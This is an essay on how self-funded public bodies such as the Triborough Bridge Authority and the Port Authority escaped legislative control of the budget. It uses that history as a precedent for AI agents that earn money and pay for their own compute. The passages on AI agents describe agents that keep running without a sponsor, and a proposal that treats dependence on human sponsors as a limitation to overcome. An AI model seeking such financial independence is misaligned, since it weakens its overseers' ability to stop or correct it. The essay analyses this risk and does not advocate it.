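# Self-funding public authorities as a precedent for AI agents that earn their own money

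## What control through the budget is, and what independent income changes

A legislature controls most public bodies by paying for them. It votes money for a limited time, usually a year, and can give a body that displeases it less, or nothing, the next time. Some public bodies escape part of this control because they have their own income. A bridge authority collects tolls, for example, and a bank regulator charges the banks it supervises. Computer scientists now discuss software that would be similarly independent because it would earn money and pay its own running costs. The record of self-funded public bodies provides evidence of how such independence affects control and which remedies have worked.

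The sponsor is whoever supplies the money and expects to direct its use. Congress is the sponsor of the US Department of Justice, and a company that pays to run a piece of software is the sponsor of that software. An appropriation is a law that lets a public body spend a stated sum for a stated purpose, usually for one year. Congress's first appropriation, in 1789, granted $639,000 "for the service of the present year," including up to $137,000 for the Department of War, according to *A History of the Senate Committee on Appropriations*. The Supreme Court held in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024) that the Constitution requires only that a law name a source of public money and the purposes of the spending, so an appropriation can run for decades without a new vote.

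Self-funding means paying running costs from one's own income instead of from money the sponsor grants, as the early US Post Office did with postage. Such income is often off-budget, meaning outside the budget the legislature debates and votes on. US federal law uses the term more narrowly, for accounts that a statute excludes from the budget totals. The *Budget Glossary* (2005) of the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, lists only the two Social Security trust funds and the Postal Service as examples. Social Security is funded mainly by a tax that Congress sets, so off-budget status alone does not make a body independent.

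A public authority is a corporation created by statute to build or run something, usually with its own board, income and debt. The Triborough authority, for example, ran toll bridges in New York City. Authorities commonly borrow by issuing revenue bonds, which are repaid from a project's income. If a bridge's tolls fall short, the bondholders cannot make taxpayers cover the difference.

An AI agent is an AI model running in software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as writing code, buying or selling. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at the AI company Anthropic that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, with little human guidance. Compute is the processing power an agent needs to run, such as an hour on a chip in a cloud company's data center.

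### Why a yearly vote gives control

A sponsor can decline to pay without making a finding or stating a reason. To dismiss an official for misconduct, the sponsor has to find the misconduct and may have to prove it in court, and to repeal a law, it has to assemble a majority. Justice Thomas wrote for the Supreme Court that the yearly appropriations process forces agencies to "regularly implore Congress" for the next year's money. The legal scholar Metzger (2021) writes in *Taking Appropriations Seriously* that the executive branch cannot act without appropriations.

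Much of this power comes from the fact that yearly appropriations expire. The money stops unless the House and the Senate both agree to renew it, so either chamber can end the funding by not acting. A standing fund has no end date, so the money continues until both chambers vote to stop it. If the President vetoes that decision, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override him. Trade associations made the point about the two chambers in the 2024 case, which concerned a financial regulator with a standing claim on the central bank's earnings. They lost because the Court found nothing in the Constitution that forbids such a fund for a civilian agency. But the majority did not dispute the effect, and Thomas wrote that Congress had "diminished this accountability."

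A sponsor seldom has to refuse money outright, because the possibility of refusal gives it bargaining power. Congress attaches riders to its appropriations, which are conditions on how an agency may use the money. Metzger finds that a deadlocked Congress uses riders and refusals of money instead of amending the laws that set policy. How far these conditions may reach is disputed. In a panel printed as Meese, Barr and colleagues' *The Appropriations Power and the Necessary and Proper Clause* (1990), William Barr, then a Justice Department official, suggested a narrow reading of the Constitution's appropriations clause as a rule of procedure, though he disclaimed any firm conclusion. On that reading, the clause lets Congress fix the total that leaves the Treasury, but any power to divide an agency's work and fund only selected parts must come from elsewhere in the Constitution. Congress could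 not, for example, use a list of funded crimes to decide whom the President may pardon. Barr's reading would narrow Congress's power to steer an agency through conditions but preserve its power to stop the agency by withholding money.

### How much income is enough

A small model with invented numbers shows when a refusal to pay works. Suppose a body needs at least *m* a year to keep running, earns *R* a year of its own and holds savings *S*. If the sponsor cuts its grant, the body stops only if *R* is below *m*, and then only when the savings have run out, which takes

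*S* / (*m* − *R*) years.

Let *m* be 100 and *S* be 80.

| Own income *R* | Yearly shortfall after the cut | Time until the body stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.8 years (under ten months) |
| 60 | 40 | 2 years |
| 120 | none; a surplus of 20 | it does not stop |

The delay grows faster than income. A body that earns 60 percent of its costs lasts two years, 14 months longer than it would with no income, while one that earns 95 percent lasts 16 years. The sponsor therefore loses most of its hold well before the body breaks even. Two years is the length of one US Congress, and a body that can wait out the legislators who cut its grant may find successors willing to restore it.

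Savings also weaken the sponsor's control. With an income of 120, the body saves 20 a year and holds 280 after ten years. If its income then fell to 60, it could keep operating for seven years, compared with two at the start. A sponsor that ignores the surplus, the income left after running costs and debt payments, makes its next refusal of funds less effective.

The model covers only survival. A body that covers its minimum may still want a grant to expand, and the sponsor can bargain over that grant as before. The model also holds *m* fixed, although real costs vary.

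### From ship money to the Appropriations Clause

Medieval English kings lived largely on hereditary income, such as rents from Crown lands and the fines and fees of the royal courts. They were supposed to govern on it and to ask Parliament for taxes only on extraordinary occasions such as war. British History Online's *Introduction, Part 1* sums this up in the old phrase that the king should "live of his own." By the seventeenth century, rising prices and growing demands meant that this income no longer covered the Crown's costs even in peacetime, and Parliament began to set terms for granting taxes. In 1628 the House of Commons refused Charles I money until he accepted the Petition of Right, which barred taxes without Parliament's consent.

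Charles then governed from 1629 to 1640 without summoning Parliament. He sold monopolies and collected customs duties that Parliament had not approved. His most notorious measure was ship money. An old law required coastal counties to supply ships, and Charles turned it into a money tax on every county, including inland ones, according to UK Parliament's *The Personal Rule of Charles I*. John Hampden, a member of Parliament, challenged the tax in court in 1637 and lost. The National Archives' teaching page *Civil War person* reports that Charles's income rose from £600,000 to £900,000 a year.

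In the model's terms, *R* had caught up with *m*, but *m* jumped when Charles imposed a new prayer book on Scotland, the Scots rose against it, and he needed an army. The Parliament he called in April 1640 refused to discuss money before its grievances, and he dissolved it within a month. After a second defeat he had to pay the Scottish army £850 a day until it left England, or about a third of his income over a year, and he called Parliament again in November. Parliament regained control through the budget after eleven years because a war had made the king poor. Neither Parliament nor the courts had found a way to take away his independent income.

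A later Parliament made the king financially independent by accident. It granted James II, who became king in 1685, the same permanent taxes as his brother Charles II, without fixing the sum they would raise. Their yield grew to £1.6 million a year. Roberts (1977), in *The Constitutional Significance of the Financial Settlement of 1690*, notes that the members could not have known this when they voted.

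After the revolution that replaced James with William III and Mary II, the Bill of Rights of 1689 declared it illegal to levy money for the Crown without Parliament's grant. That closed the route Charles I had used but did not settle how long a grant should last, which the Commons debated in March 1690. Grey's *Debates in 1690*, a member's own notes of the speeches, records Sir Joseph Williamson's warning that "when Princes have not needed Money, they have not needed us." Another member, Hutchinson, feared a thrifty king more than a spendthrift one, because he could build up a reserve (*S*) and rely on it to destroy the country's liberties.

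Sir John Lowther, by contrast, thought the new king had earned the nation's gratitude and should have his revenue for life. Ettrick complained of keeping a king on "Board-wages" and blamed the disasters of Charles I's reign on Parliament's failure to grant him a revenue for life. In his view, the short grant had driven Charles to levy ship money. The Commons compromised by voting half of the excise, a tax on goods such as beer, for the lives of the king and queen, and the customs for only four years.

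Parliament's yearly control of money was still incomplete in 1689. British History Online's *Introduction, Part 3* calls its progress toward annual estimates and accounts "gradual and uncertain." Parliament also kept granting the monarch money for life to cover the royal household and the civil government, and it secured the right to intervene in that spending only in 1782, as Justice Alito recounts in his dissent in the 2024 case. Still, Parliament's control was clearly growing. The French kings, by contrast, had permanent revenues from the Estates General, the national assembly, and ruled from 1614 to 1789 without convening it (Stiff, 2020, *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*).

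The framers of the US Constitution wrote the English lesson into law. Under the Appropriations Clause, no money may leave the Treasury "but in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law." James Madison, arguing for ratification in *Federalist* No. 58, called the power over the purse "the most complete and effectual weapon" the people's representatives could have for redressing grievances. The Constitution also bars army appropriations longer than two years. It sets no such limit on other spending, so standing funds for civilian agencies are lawful. However, a later statute makes agencies hand most of their receipts to the Treasury so that they stay dependent on Congress.

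### What the sponsor keeps

Funding is one of several ways to control a public body. A legislature can also change the law that created the body, or abolish the body. The government can appoint and remove its leaders, audit its accounts and, as a last resort, stop it by force. If the body funds itself, they can no longer threaten to stop paying it, but they keep these other powers.

The financial regulator in the 2024 case shows that control over an agency's budget is separate from the power to dismiss its head. Congress had protected the regulator's director from dismissal except for cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020. From then on, a President could dismiss the director without cause, though Congress still did not vote on the regulator's budget.

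But these powers are harder to use than a refusal to pay. Changing a law takes majorities that letting funding lapse does not. An audit informs the sponsor but compels nobody. According to Stiff, GAO investigates all receipt and use of public money, yet the executive branch has never considered itself bound by GAO's legal opinions. Force is destructive, and in the English case it meant a civil war and the execution of the king. Independent income can also weaken the other controls indirectly. Historians whom Stiff cites hold that eighteenth-century kings used the revenues Parliament had granted them to influence its members, who were supposed to check royal power.

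### Why the comparison with AI agents arises

Most AI agents today depend on a sponsor as completely as any ministry does. Qu and colleagues write that a person or company ordinarily supplies the agent's accounts, compute and means of payment, and can stop it by shutting down the process or withdrawing its credentials. They also describe an agent that holds funds and earns at least what it costs to run. Such an agent may keep running after its operator loses interest or disappears.

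Some designers want AI agents to become financially independent. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain-based payment systems, treats reliance on human sponsors as a limitation to overcome and describes how an agent could put part of its earnings toward renting compute. By contrast, the members of Parliament who spoke against granting the king a revenue for life in 1690 wanted him to keep relying on them for money, because this obliged him to call Parliament.

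The distinction between money and the other means of control applies at least partly to AI agents. Qu and colleagues note that an agent at the stage where it only pays its own costs still runs on a particular host, and shutting down that host can disable it whatever its balance. But the agent keeps running until someone with the power to stop it decides to. When the owner of an ordinary agent forgets about it, goes bankrupt or dies, the bills go unpaid and the compute provider cuts it off without anyone having judged whether it should continue.

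## How the Triborough authority turned tolls into lasting independence

New York State created the Triborough Bridge Authority in 1933 to finish a bridge between Manhattan, the Bronx and Queens that the city had begun in 1929 but could no longer afford. The federal government bought $35 million of its bonds. The authority was supposed to dissolve and leave the bridge to the city once tolls had repaid the debt, but it still exists. For more than thirty years it was the financial base of Robert Moses, who joined its board in 1934 and became chairman in 1936. Moses also ran the city's parks and the state parks on Long Island, and he never held elected office.

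Most later accounts of the authority's finances start from Robert Caro's *The Power Broker* (1974), a hostile biography of Robert Moses. Much of the financial detail is also in *The Power Broker III* (1974), a magazine version of part of the book.

### A body designed to end

Legislatures had set up almost every earlier American authority to build one bridge, tunnel or sewer system. The authority sold enough bonds to pay for the project, repaid them by a fixed date, stopped charging tolls, gave the project to the city and dissolved. The first Triborough act followed this pattern, according to Caro. The authority was to last five years, or longer if it still had bonds to repay. No bond could run longer than forty years, and the authority could owe no more than $35 million. The legislature did not appropriate the authority's money each year, but these limits on time and debt gave it some of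 the control that a yearly vote would have.

The law still limits how long the authority can exist. Under the current section 552(2) of the Public Authorities Law, published in the New York State Senate's *Triborough bridge and tunnel authority*, the authority continues until its bonds and other obligations "have been paid in full." Its property then passes to the city, except for rights in a convention center, which go to the state.

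The tolls came in much faster than the planners had expected. The Henry Hudson Bridge, which belonged to a separate authority that Moses also controlled, needed 1.56 million cars a year at ten cents each to cover the payments on $3.1 million of bonds. It drew nearly 6.5 million cars in 1937, its first full year, and more than 10.3 million in 1938. The Triborough Bridge took in $2.9 million in 1938 and owed about $1.8 million in debt payments. Upkeep was cheap. Painting the Henry Hudson Bridge cost $18,000 and was needed only once every four years.

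Under the original acts, Moses could use surplus toll income only to retire bonds early, so he would lose a bridge sooner if it earned more. Caro estimates that drivers would have paid off the Henry Hudson Bridge in ten years or less instead of forty.

### The 1937 amendment

In January 1937, Governor Herbert Lehman signed an amendment Moses had drafted. It let the authority build a second toll bridge, the Bronx-Whitestone, and owe up to $53 million. In a section about bonds, far from the passage on how long the authority would last, Moses added a power to refund bonds, which means paying off old bonds by issuing new ones. The New York State Senate's *Bonds of the authority* (2014) shows the power still in force as part of section 561. The authority may replace bonds "whether the bonds to be refunded have or have not matured," and may use the same new issue to raise money for any other purpose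 the law allows.

One sentence in the act let the Triborough authority issue forty-year bonds, call them in after thirty-nine years and issue new ones for another forty. Reuben Lazarus, who drafted bills for two New York mayors, told Robert Caro that this sentence was a "gimmick" that changed the whole act. Section 552 still required the authority to dissolve once it had paid its debts, but the authority could now decide whether to ever finish paying them.

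Caro argues that legislators would have rejected the amendment if they had understood it. His evidence includes what city officials remembered decades later. The refinancing was public, and the headline of the New York Herald Tribune's *Lehman Signs Bill Unifying Bridge Projects* (1937) gave both the $53 million and the plan to repay the $35 million. Legislators could therefore easily have known that they were approving a refinancing and a second bridge, but they may well have missed that the authority could refinance and build again whenever it liked.

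Living New Deal's *Bronx-Whitestone Bridge* quotes Moses's account of the bond exchange from a 1970 book. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the federal agency that held the old bonds, traded them for $28.5 million in new bonds and $7 million in cash. If those new bonds were part of the $53 million, about $24.5 million remained for private buyers. Subtracting the cash payment leaves $17.5 million, close to the $18 million Caro gives as the cost of the new bridge. The authority had raised its debt by half and gained a second source of tolls.

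### Repaying the debt or borrowing again

Round numbers based on the $35 million issue show what the new power was worth. Suppose the bonds pay 4 percent interest and the tolls leave $3 million a year after running costs. Level payments over forty years would take about $1.8 million a year, leaving a surplus of $1.2 million. If the authority instead pays all $3 million to its bondholders, its debt after *n* years, in millions of dollars, is

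35 × 1.04ⁿ − 3 × (1.04ⁿ − 1) / 0.04.

The debt reaches zero after about sixteen years. Suppose instead that every ten years the authority borrows enough to bring its debt back up to $35 million and spends the new money on a highway.

| Year | Debt if all income retires bonds | Debt if the authority borrows again every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $35 million | $35 million |
| 10 | $16 million | $16 million, then $35 million again |
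| 16 | none; the city gets the bridge | $24 million |
| 20 | none | $16 million, then $35 million again |
| 30 | none | $16 million, then $35 million again |

In the last column, the authority is always at least six years from having to dissolve, and it gets about $19 million to spend every decade. It can repeat this cycle indefinitely as long as traffic holds up. If it uses the new money to build something that also collects tolls, its next loan can be larger.

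Borrowing also gave the authority its money sooner. Saving a surplus of $1 million a year would take ten years to raise $10 million, but pledging the same surplus to lenders would raise more than that at once. Caro estimates that each dollar of yearly tolls could support about eighteen dollars of bonds, so the $4.5 million Moses's authorities earned in 1938 could support $81 million.

That multiple is on the high side. At 4 percent interest over forty years, a dollar a year repays just under $20 of debt, but lenders first demanded income of 1.75 or 2 times the yearly payments, which cuts the multiple to ten or eleven. On the best terms Caro thought bankers might accept, 2.75 percent interest and income of 1.4 times the payments, the multiple is about seventeen.

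The actual sequence of bond issues was less regular than the example. In March 1945 the Triborough Bridge Authority (1945) announced a sale of $110 million, which it called the largest issue of revenue bonds ever underwritten. The new bonds paid 2 or 2.25 percent and replaced bonds that paid up to 3.25 percent. The authority estimated that necessary postwar construction would cost only $2.75 million. It promised to keep the final repayment date at 1980 and to use the savings to clear the debt as early as possible. Under the forty-year rule, bonds sold in 1937 had to be repaid by 1977. In eight years, then, the final date had moved by only a few years, while the debt had roughly doubled.

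After reducing its debt, the authority borrowed again. In 1952 it sold another $215 million of bonds at an interest cost below 2 percent, according to a letter from Moses (1954) to an official of the US Conference of Mayors. It opened the Throgs Neck Bridge in 1961 and the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge in 1964.

### What the surplus bought

Moses had long wanted a permanent staff of engineers, architects and draftsmen, but the legislature would pay only to design current projects. Toll money let him design projects that no elected body had asked for. When a federal grant became available, or when voters grew angry enough about traffic, he could offer a finished plan with a site, drawings, a cost estimate and often some of the money.

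The city didn't have enough engineers to draw up an alternative or enough cash to build one. A mayor who preferred another route had to find money for new studies and risk losing the federal grant during the delay. Moses might also withdraw the authority's own contribution. Officials could still refuse, but they would then have to explain to voters why the city had lost a bridge or a highway. Moses had used ready plans even before he had toll revenue. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1975) notes that his early success with state parks left him with surplus funds for planning, so he had projects waiting when Depression relief money arrived.

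The surplus also bought political support. Triborough spent about $1 million a year on public relations retainers, legal fees and insurance commissions, and Caro found that Moses distributed these among city and state politicians according to their influence. The recipients tended to defend his powers. Eighteenth-century kings had spent their revenues on members of Parliament in much the same way. Outsiders could not easily trace the payments, because courts treated an authority's records as those of a private corporation.

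In 1938, during a dispute over hiring, Mayor Fiorello La Guardia told Robert Moses, whom he had appointed to the Triborough board, that the bondholders had no say in how the city ran its affairs. Moses advised him to read the contracts. La Guardia's lawyers confirmed that the authority had written its powers into its agreements with bondholders, so ordinary legislation largely could not change those powers. Without proof of wrongdoing, the mayor could not remove Moses from the board until his term ended three years later. He could dismiss Moses as parks commissioner, but he would then have had to explain to the public why large projects had stalled.

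Yet La Guardia could still beat Moses where Moses needed city money or a mayoral appointment. 99% Invisible's *The Power Broker #7*, a podcast episode covering several chapters of Caro's book, recounts how the mayor kept Moses off the new tunnel authority, cut his parks budget and canceled park projects. In 1938 Moses gave a speech to win public support for a $245 million housing program under his control. La Guardia had the city's radio station go off the air while its technicians pretended to broadcast the speech, then refused to pay for the brochures. Moses had no tolls to rely on in that fight, and he lost.

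### Mergers and the pooling of tolls

Triborough also grew by absorbing other authorities. In 1940 it merged with the New York City Parkway Authority, which brought in the Henry Hudson, Marine Parkway and Cross Bay bridges. In 1946 it merged with the New York City Tunnel Authority, which ran the Queens-Midtown Tunnel and was building another between Brooklyn and the Battery, at the southern tip of Manhattan.

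The legislature put one restriction on the second merger. Under section 552-a, in the New York State Senate's *Consolidation* (2014), the combined authority may not use tolls from one predecessor's projects to pay bonds that the other issued before the merger. The restriction does not cover bonds issued after the merger, including refunding bonds, so the authority could pool the income of all its bridges and tunnels by replacing the old bonds. Pooling made lending to the authority safer because crossings with surpluses could cover shortfalls at others. The Port of New York Authority, which runs crossings between New York and New Jersey, had combined its debts in 1935 so that surpluses from the Holland Tunnel could support bridges that lost money.

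### How much did the tolls explain?

In January 1939, Moses proposed a bridge where the Brooklyn-Battery Tunnel now runs. Bridges over navigable water needed federal approval, and in July the War Department refused, saying the bridge could obstruct access to the Brooklyn Navy Yard. The state law that carried out the 1940 merger also took away Triborough's right to build the bridge. Toll income could not replace the federal permit, and the legislature could still withdraw the authority's power to build. Moses did get control of the tunnel through a later merger.

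An earlier fight fits less well with the idea that Moses's power came from self-funding. Kermit Project's *Bronx New Deal* cites a 1934 newspaper report that the authority would receive $42.2 million from the Public Works Administration, the federal agency then paying for much of the bridge. The agency's head, Harold Ickes, asked La Guardia three times to remove Moses from the board, according to Time's *Spitework*. Ickes then issued an order that he described as separating federal from local government. Moses refused to give up either of his jobs, and the newspapers called the order political revenge.

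Moses's popularity protected him before toll income did. President Franklin Roosevelt disliked him intensely but had to back down because the public supported Moses. The authority had no tolls at the time, since the Triborough Bridge did not open until July 1936, and it depended on Washington for money. Washington could have stopped the payments, but only by halting a bridge that New Yorkers wanted.

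Historians who view Moses more favorably give this outside support more weight. Ballon and Jackson (2007), in *Robert Moses and the Modern City*, recall that the press and public admired him in the 1930s for turning federal aid into public works. According to Salon (2014), their larger claim is that New York later recovered because of his highways and housing. In *The Mosaic Persuasion*, the sociologist Nathan Glazer welcomed the volume as the "counter-Caro" book he had been waiting for. A reviewer in Democracy Journal found that the essays add detail to the familiar story without clearly supporting either side. Much of this argument concerns whether Moses was good for the city, but the refunding clause would have worked the same way whether he was or not.

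Where Moses's power came from is a separate question, on which Caro's critics have a point. The 1975 review in Partisan Review objects that Caro makes Moses solely responsible for the city's building program. According to the review, Moses succeeded by giving powerful economic and political groups what they wanted, without becoming their servant.

Tolls made Moses hard to remove and paid for drawing up his plans, but some of Caro's own evidence also shows that other governments supplied much of the money to carry them out. In 1946 Moses became the city's construction coordinator, a new post that made him its representative to state and federal agencies. Those agencies paid most of the cost of the projects he negotiated, and for years mayors heard Washington's position only from him. Caro also found that the state had lent authorities hundreds of millions of dollars that it never expected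 them to repay, and that the city bought land for their projects.

### The Golden Gate district

An authority could also survive without refinancing its debt. Edwin Rubenstein, an economist at the conservative Manhattan Institute, wrote in the early 1990s that he knew of no public authority in New York State that had gone out of business, although several had merged into Triborough. In California, the Golden Gate Bridge and Highway District repaid all its original bonds and kept operating.

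In November 1930, voters in the Golden Gate Bridge district approved $35 million of bonds by 145,057 to 46,954. They pledged their taxable property as security, so these were not pure revenue bonds, but tolls covered the whole debt. The chief engineer's plan, reproduced by the Museum of the City of San Francisco, was to retire the bonds by the fortieth year, when the bridge "can become free." The Golden Gate Bridge, Highway and Transportation District's *Bond Measure Passes* records that the district retired the last of them in 1971, after paying nearly $39 million in interest.

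The district had already fought off one attempt to take its tolls. In 1959 business leaders and state legislators proposed a Golden Gate Authority to run the San Francisco region's bridges, ports and airports. *The Defeat of the Golden Gate Authority* (Dyble, 2012) describes how the district's general manager used a generous expense account to lobby legislators while its directors turned three counties against the plan. A new bill passed the state Assembly 54 to 14 in 1961, and most of the Senate appeared to support it.

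The bill then stalled in the Senate Transportation Committee on a six-to-six vote. The chairman, Randolph Collier, came from the district's smallest county, where constituents held contracts for the bridge's advertising. Dyble suspects the tie was carefully planned, because supporters could have reintroduced a bill that had lost outright. The district later gave Collier a victory dinner. But local officials had their own reasons to oppose the proposed replacement, another independent body funded by tolls, which one city manager called a "financially healthy monster."

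By the late 1960s the Golden Gate Bridge district was so unpopular that its end in 1971 seemed certain, Dyble writes in her dissertation, *Paying the Toll*. Instead, the legislature authorized it to plan public transit for the highway corridor across the bridge through Assembly Bill 584 of November 10, 1969, according to Bay Crossings' *How the Golden Gate Bridge Brought Ferries Back to the Bay*, and its name gained the word "Transportation". The district set up a bus division in June 1970 and started a ferry on August 15. By 1971 it controlled all the major bus and ferry routes between San Francisco and the counties to the north.

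Dyble thinks the district ensured its survival by running buses and ferries. The district's own history, *Golden Gate Ferry Celebrates 50 Years of Serving the Bay Area*, attributes them to congestion on the bridge and traces the ferries to a 1967 request from San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. These explanations can both be true, since traffic on the bridge was a real problem and the district had toll income to spend on it just when it needed a reason to continue.

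## How bondholders and courts protected an authority's income

La Guardia's lawyers found in 1938 that ordinary legislation could do little to change what Triborough had promised its bondholders. Other authorities had similar protection. As the New Jersey Superior Court explained in *United States Trust Company v. State* (1975), investors who lend to an authority depend on its income but have no say in how it is run, so they received covenants, which are binding promises. An authority may promise to keep its tolls high enough to pay its debts, and the state may promise not to reduce the authority's powers or income while any bonds remain unpaid.

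A legislature can normally repeal laws passed by an earlier one. But the Contract Clause of the US Constitution bars states from passing any law "impairing the Obligation of Contracts," and since 1810 the Supreme Court has applied the clause to a state's own contracts as well as private ones. When investors buy bonds that carry a state covenant, the covenant becomes part of a contract with them. If a later legislature repeals the covenant, the investors can ask a court to declare the repeal void. The clause does not apply to Congress, so a federal agency cannot use it to challenge a repeal by Congress.

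*N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 563* contains New York State's promises to Triborough's lenders. The state agrees not to limit the authority's right to run its crossings or its right to collect enough in tolls to cover its costs and keep its agreements with bondholders. It also agrees to bar competing road crossings of the East River, except on a short stretch between the Queensboro Bridge and a line extended from 73rd Street in Manhattan. South of the Queensboro Bridge, the ban exempts bridges and tunnels that carry only rail transit.

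Without this covenant, the state could have reduced Triborough's income by building a free bridge nearby. The promises lasted until Triborough had paid its bonds in full, and it could keep replacing old bonds with new ones. Each new issue gave another group of lenders the same claim, unless the legislature changed the terms before Triborough sold the bonds.

### The Port Authority and the railroads

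The leading case on covenants concerns the Port of New York Authority, now called the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which the two states created in 1921. The authority could not levy taxes or pledge either state's credit. In 1931 the states set up a general reserve fund, which pooled surpluses from the Holland Tunnel and the authority's other facilities until it equaled a tenth of the outstanding bonds. The fund reached that level in 1946. From 1952 the authority pledged this fund as security for its bonds instead of backing each issue with the tolls of one bridge.

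Commuter railroads threatened the reserve fund because they lost money. In 1958 a bill in the New Jersey legislature would have had the authority take over and run the passenger lines between the two states. The authority opposed the bill and, while legislators were still debating it, added a clause to its bond contracts to obstruct the plan. The clause required the authority to certify, before issuing bonds for a new facility against the reserve fund, that they would not "materially impair the sound credit standing" of the authority. The bill did not pass. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts this history in *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977) and calls the clause a retaliation "in a sense."

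Two years later, officials proposed that the authority buy the Hudson & Manhattan Railroad, a bankrupt private commuter line under the Hudson River. A New Jersey Senate committee suggested reassuring lenders with a "constitutionally protected statutory covenant" that would limit any further rail losses. The committee's chairman, Senator Farley, seems to have had doubts about such a promise. He told a Port Authority commissioner that one legislature could not bind another on policy "five, ten, or twenty years hence."

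The two states enacted the covenant in 1962, in the same legislation that let the authority buy the Hudson & Manhattan railroad and build the World Trade Center. They promised each other and the bondholders that the authority would not spend its pledged income or reserves on railroads, with a few exceptions. It could run the Hudson & Manhattan as it then existed and carry freight. It could add a passenger line that paid for itself, and the parties later agreed that a state subsidy could count toward the line's income. It could add a passenger line that lost money only if the yearly losses on all its passenger rail, including the Hudson & Manhattan, stayed within a tenth of the reserve fund.

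When opponents challenged the covenant in court, both states defended it and won. The authority took over the railroad in September 1962 and renamed it PATH. It expected PATH's losses to level off at about $6.6 million a year, just inside the limit.

| | 1962 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve fund | $69 million | $173 million |
| Permitted rail deficit (one-tenth of the fund) | $6.9 million | $17.3 million |
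| PATH deficit | $6.6 million (projected) | $24.9 million |
| Room for new loss-making lines | $0.3 million | none; $7.6 million over the limit |

PATH's losses grew faster than the reserve fund because the fare stayed at 30 cents despite recommendations to raise it. By 1973 the authority could not issue bonds for any new passenger line that failed to pay for itself. The reserve fund would have had to grow to $249 million to bring even the existing deficit within the limit. The fund was set at a tenth of the authority's bonds, so the authority would have needed about $2.5 billion in bonds outstanding.

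The authority's net revenues doubled from $68 million in 1961 to $137 million in 1973, and over those years it took in $583 million more than its debt payments required. But the covenant tied the permitted losses to the size of the reserve fund, so higher toll income did not raise the limit.

### Two repeals

In November 1972 the governors of New York and New Jersey agreed on a plan to extend rail service to Kennedy Airport and to Plainfield, New Jersey. The authority would pay a little under $300 million of the estimated $650 million cost. To make this possible, the states repealed the covenant for bonds issued after May 10, 1973, but left it in force for bonds that investors had bought between 1962 and that date.

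The Supreme Court later said that the states undoubtedly had the power to make this change, but the change did little at first because the authority had already issued well over $1 billion of bonds under the covenant. United States Trust Company, a New York bank representing some of the bondholders, estimated that the old bonds would keep the restriction in force until about 2007. A legislature that relied on prospective repeal alone would have waited more than thirty years for full control over how the authority spent its income.

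The rail plan collapsed. The estimated cost of the Plainfield line rose sharply, New Jersey would not increase its share, and the expected federal grant did not come through. By early 1974 New Jersey had a new governor and the country had an oil shortage. Both legislatures then repealed the covenant for the old bonds as well. Governor Malcolm Wilson of New York signed "with great reluctance," called the covenant a solemn pledge of the state, and said he wanted the courts to settle whether it was valid. United States Trust sued New Jersey on the day its governor signed the repeal.

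The bank lost in the state courts. The trial judge found no evidence of lasting harm to bondholders. The bonds' price had dropped after the repeal but later recovered, and their credit rating stayed at "A" throughout. The authority's other promises to lenders also remained in force. For example, it could not issue new bonds unless its net income in its best year was at least 130 percent of the highest yearly debt payment it would face after issuing them. The judge held that the need for public transport justified a change of this size, and New Jersey's highest court agreed.

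### The 1977 ruling

The US Supreme Court reversed the decision 4–3, with two justices taking no part. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a state may impair its own contract only if doing so is "reasonable and necessary to serve an important public purpose." Courts usually defer to legislatures on such questions, but Blackmun thought they should defer less when a state breaks its own promise, because "a governmental entity can always find a use for extra money."

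Blackmun found that the repeal failed both parts of the test, being neither necessary nor reasonable. It was unnecessary because the states had milder options. They might have exempted only the money from new toll increases, adjusted the formula for permitted deficits or made it easier for bondholders to consent to a change. They could also have left the covenant alone and paid for trains with taxes on gasoline or parking. He found the repeal unreasonable because the states had known in 1962 that commuter railroads lost money and that the region needed them. Concern about pollution and energy had grown since then, but he considered this a change of degree.

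Under the ruling, states could still break some promises to bondholders. A state cannot bargain away its police power, its general power to legislate for health, safety and welfare. Blackmun wrote that if a state promised lenders it would keep a bridge open, it could still close the bridge for safety reasons. The 1962 covenant, however, dealt only with money. It limited how the authority spent its tolls, and the states could not simply cancel it, because states have always been able to bind themselves to repay debts.

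They could also have asked the bondholders for permission, since the bond contracts allowed the authority to spend more on transit if the holders of 60 percent of the bonds agreed. The authority had commissioned a study of this option in 1971 from the investment bank First Boston. The bank proposed adding a surcharge to bridge and tunnel tolls and using it to back new transit bonds, which would have left the old reserves untouched. It concluded that the authority would probably have to pay existing bondholders more interest to win their votes, and there was evidence that even this might fail because the voting procedure was unwieldy.

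Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that voters must be able to replace their representatives and get different policies, and that defeated politicians should not preserve their own policies by writing them into contracts. He also thought the majority's alternatives were unrealistic. Federal law required tolls on interstate bridges to be reasonable, and officials might reject an increase if the authority could only save the money. He did not think lenders needed the courts' help, because a state that treated them badly would find it harder to borrow again.

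The trial record supports Brennan's claim that the bondholders lost very little. But small losses also made the covenant cheaper to remove. The majority noted that the states could still take the bondholders' rights by eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use, if they paid fair compensation, which Brennan thought would come to little or nothing. On that view, the states lost because they had repealed the covenant without offering to pay. It is unclear whether a milder change without payment would have survived. The majority declined to say, and Chief Justice Warren Burger, whose vote it needed, stressed that the Court had approved none of the alternatives.

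### Two attempts to supervise tolls

The 1962 covenant restricted what an authority could do with its money, but other disputes concerned who could decide how much it charged. The New Jersey Highway Authority ran the Garden State Parkway, a toll road along the state's coast. When the state created the authority in 1952, it promised bondholders not to limit the authority's right to collect the tolls it needed, and the statute exempted those tolls from supervision by any other state agency. A law that took effect in January 1974 nonetheless required the governor and a senior finance official to approve any toll change or new bond issue. It also gave the governor ten days to veto anything in the minutes of the authority's meetings.

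The banks representing the bondholders sued, and in *Fidelity Union Trust Co. v. NJ Highway Auth* (1978) the New Jersey Superior Court struck down the governor's power over tolls. The bond contracts required net toll revenue of at least 120 percent of yearly debt payments and set out a procedure for raising tolls if revenue fell short. The new law set no deadline for the governor's consent, so bondholders might have had to sue both the governor and the authority to get an increase they were already owed. The judge upheld most of the governor's veto over minutes, partly because the public had an interest in keeping authorities out of side projects that might endanger their finances. But the governor could not use the veto to block steps promised to bondholders, such as buying insurance.

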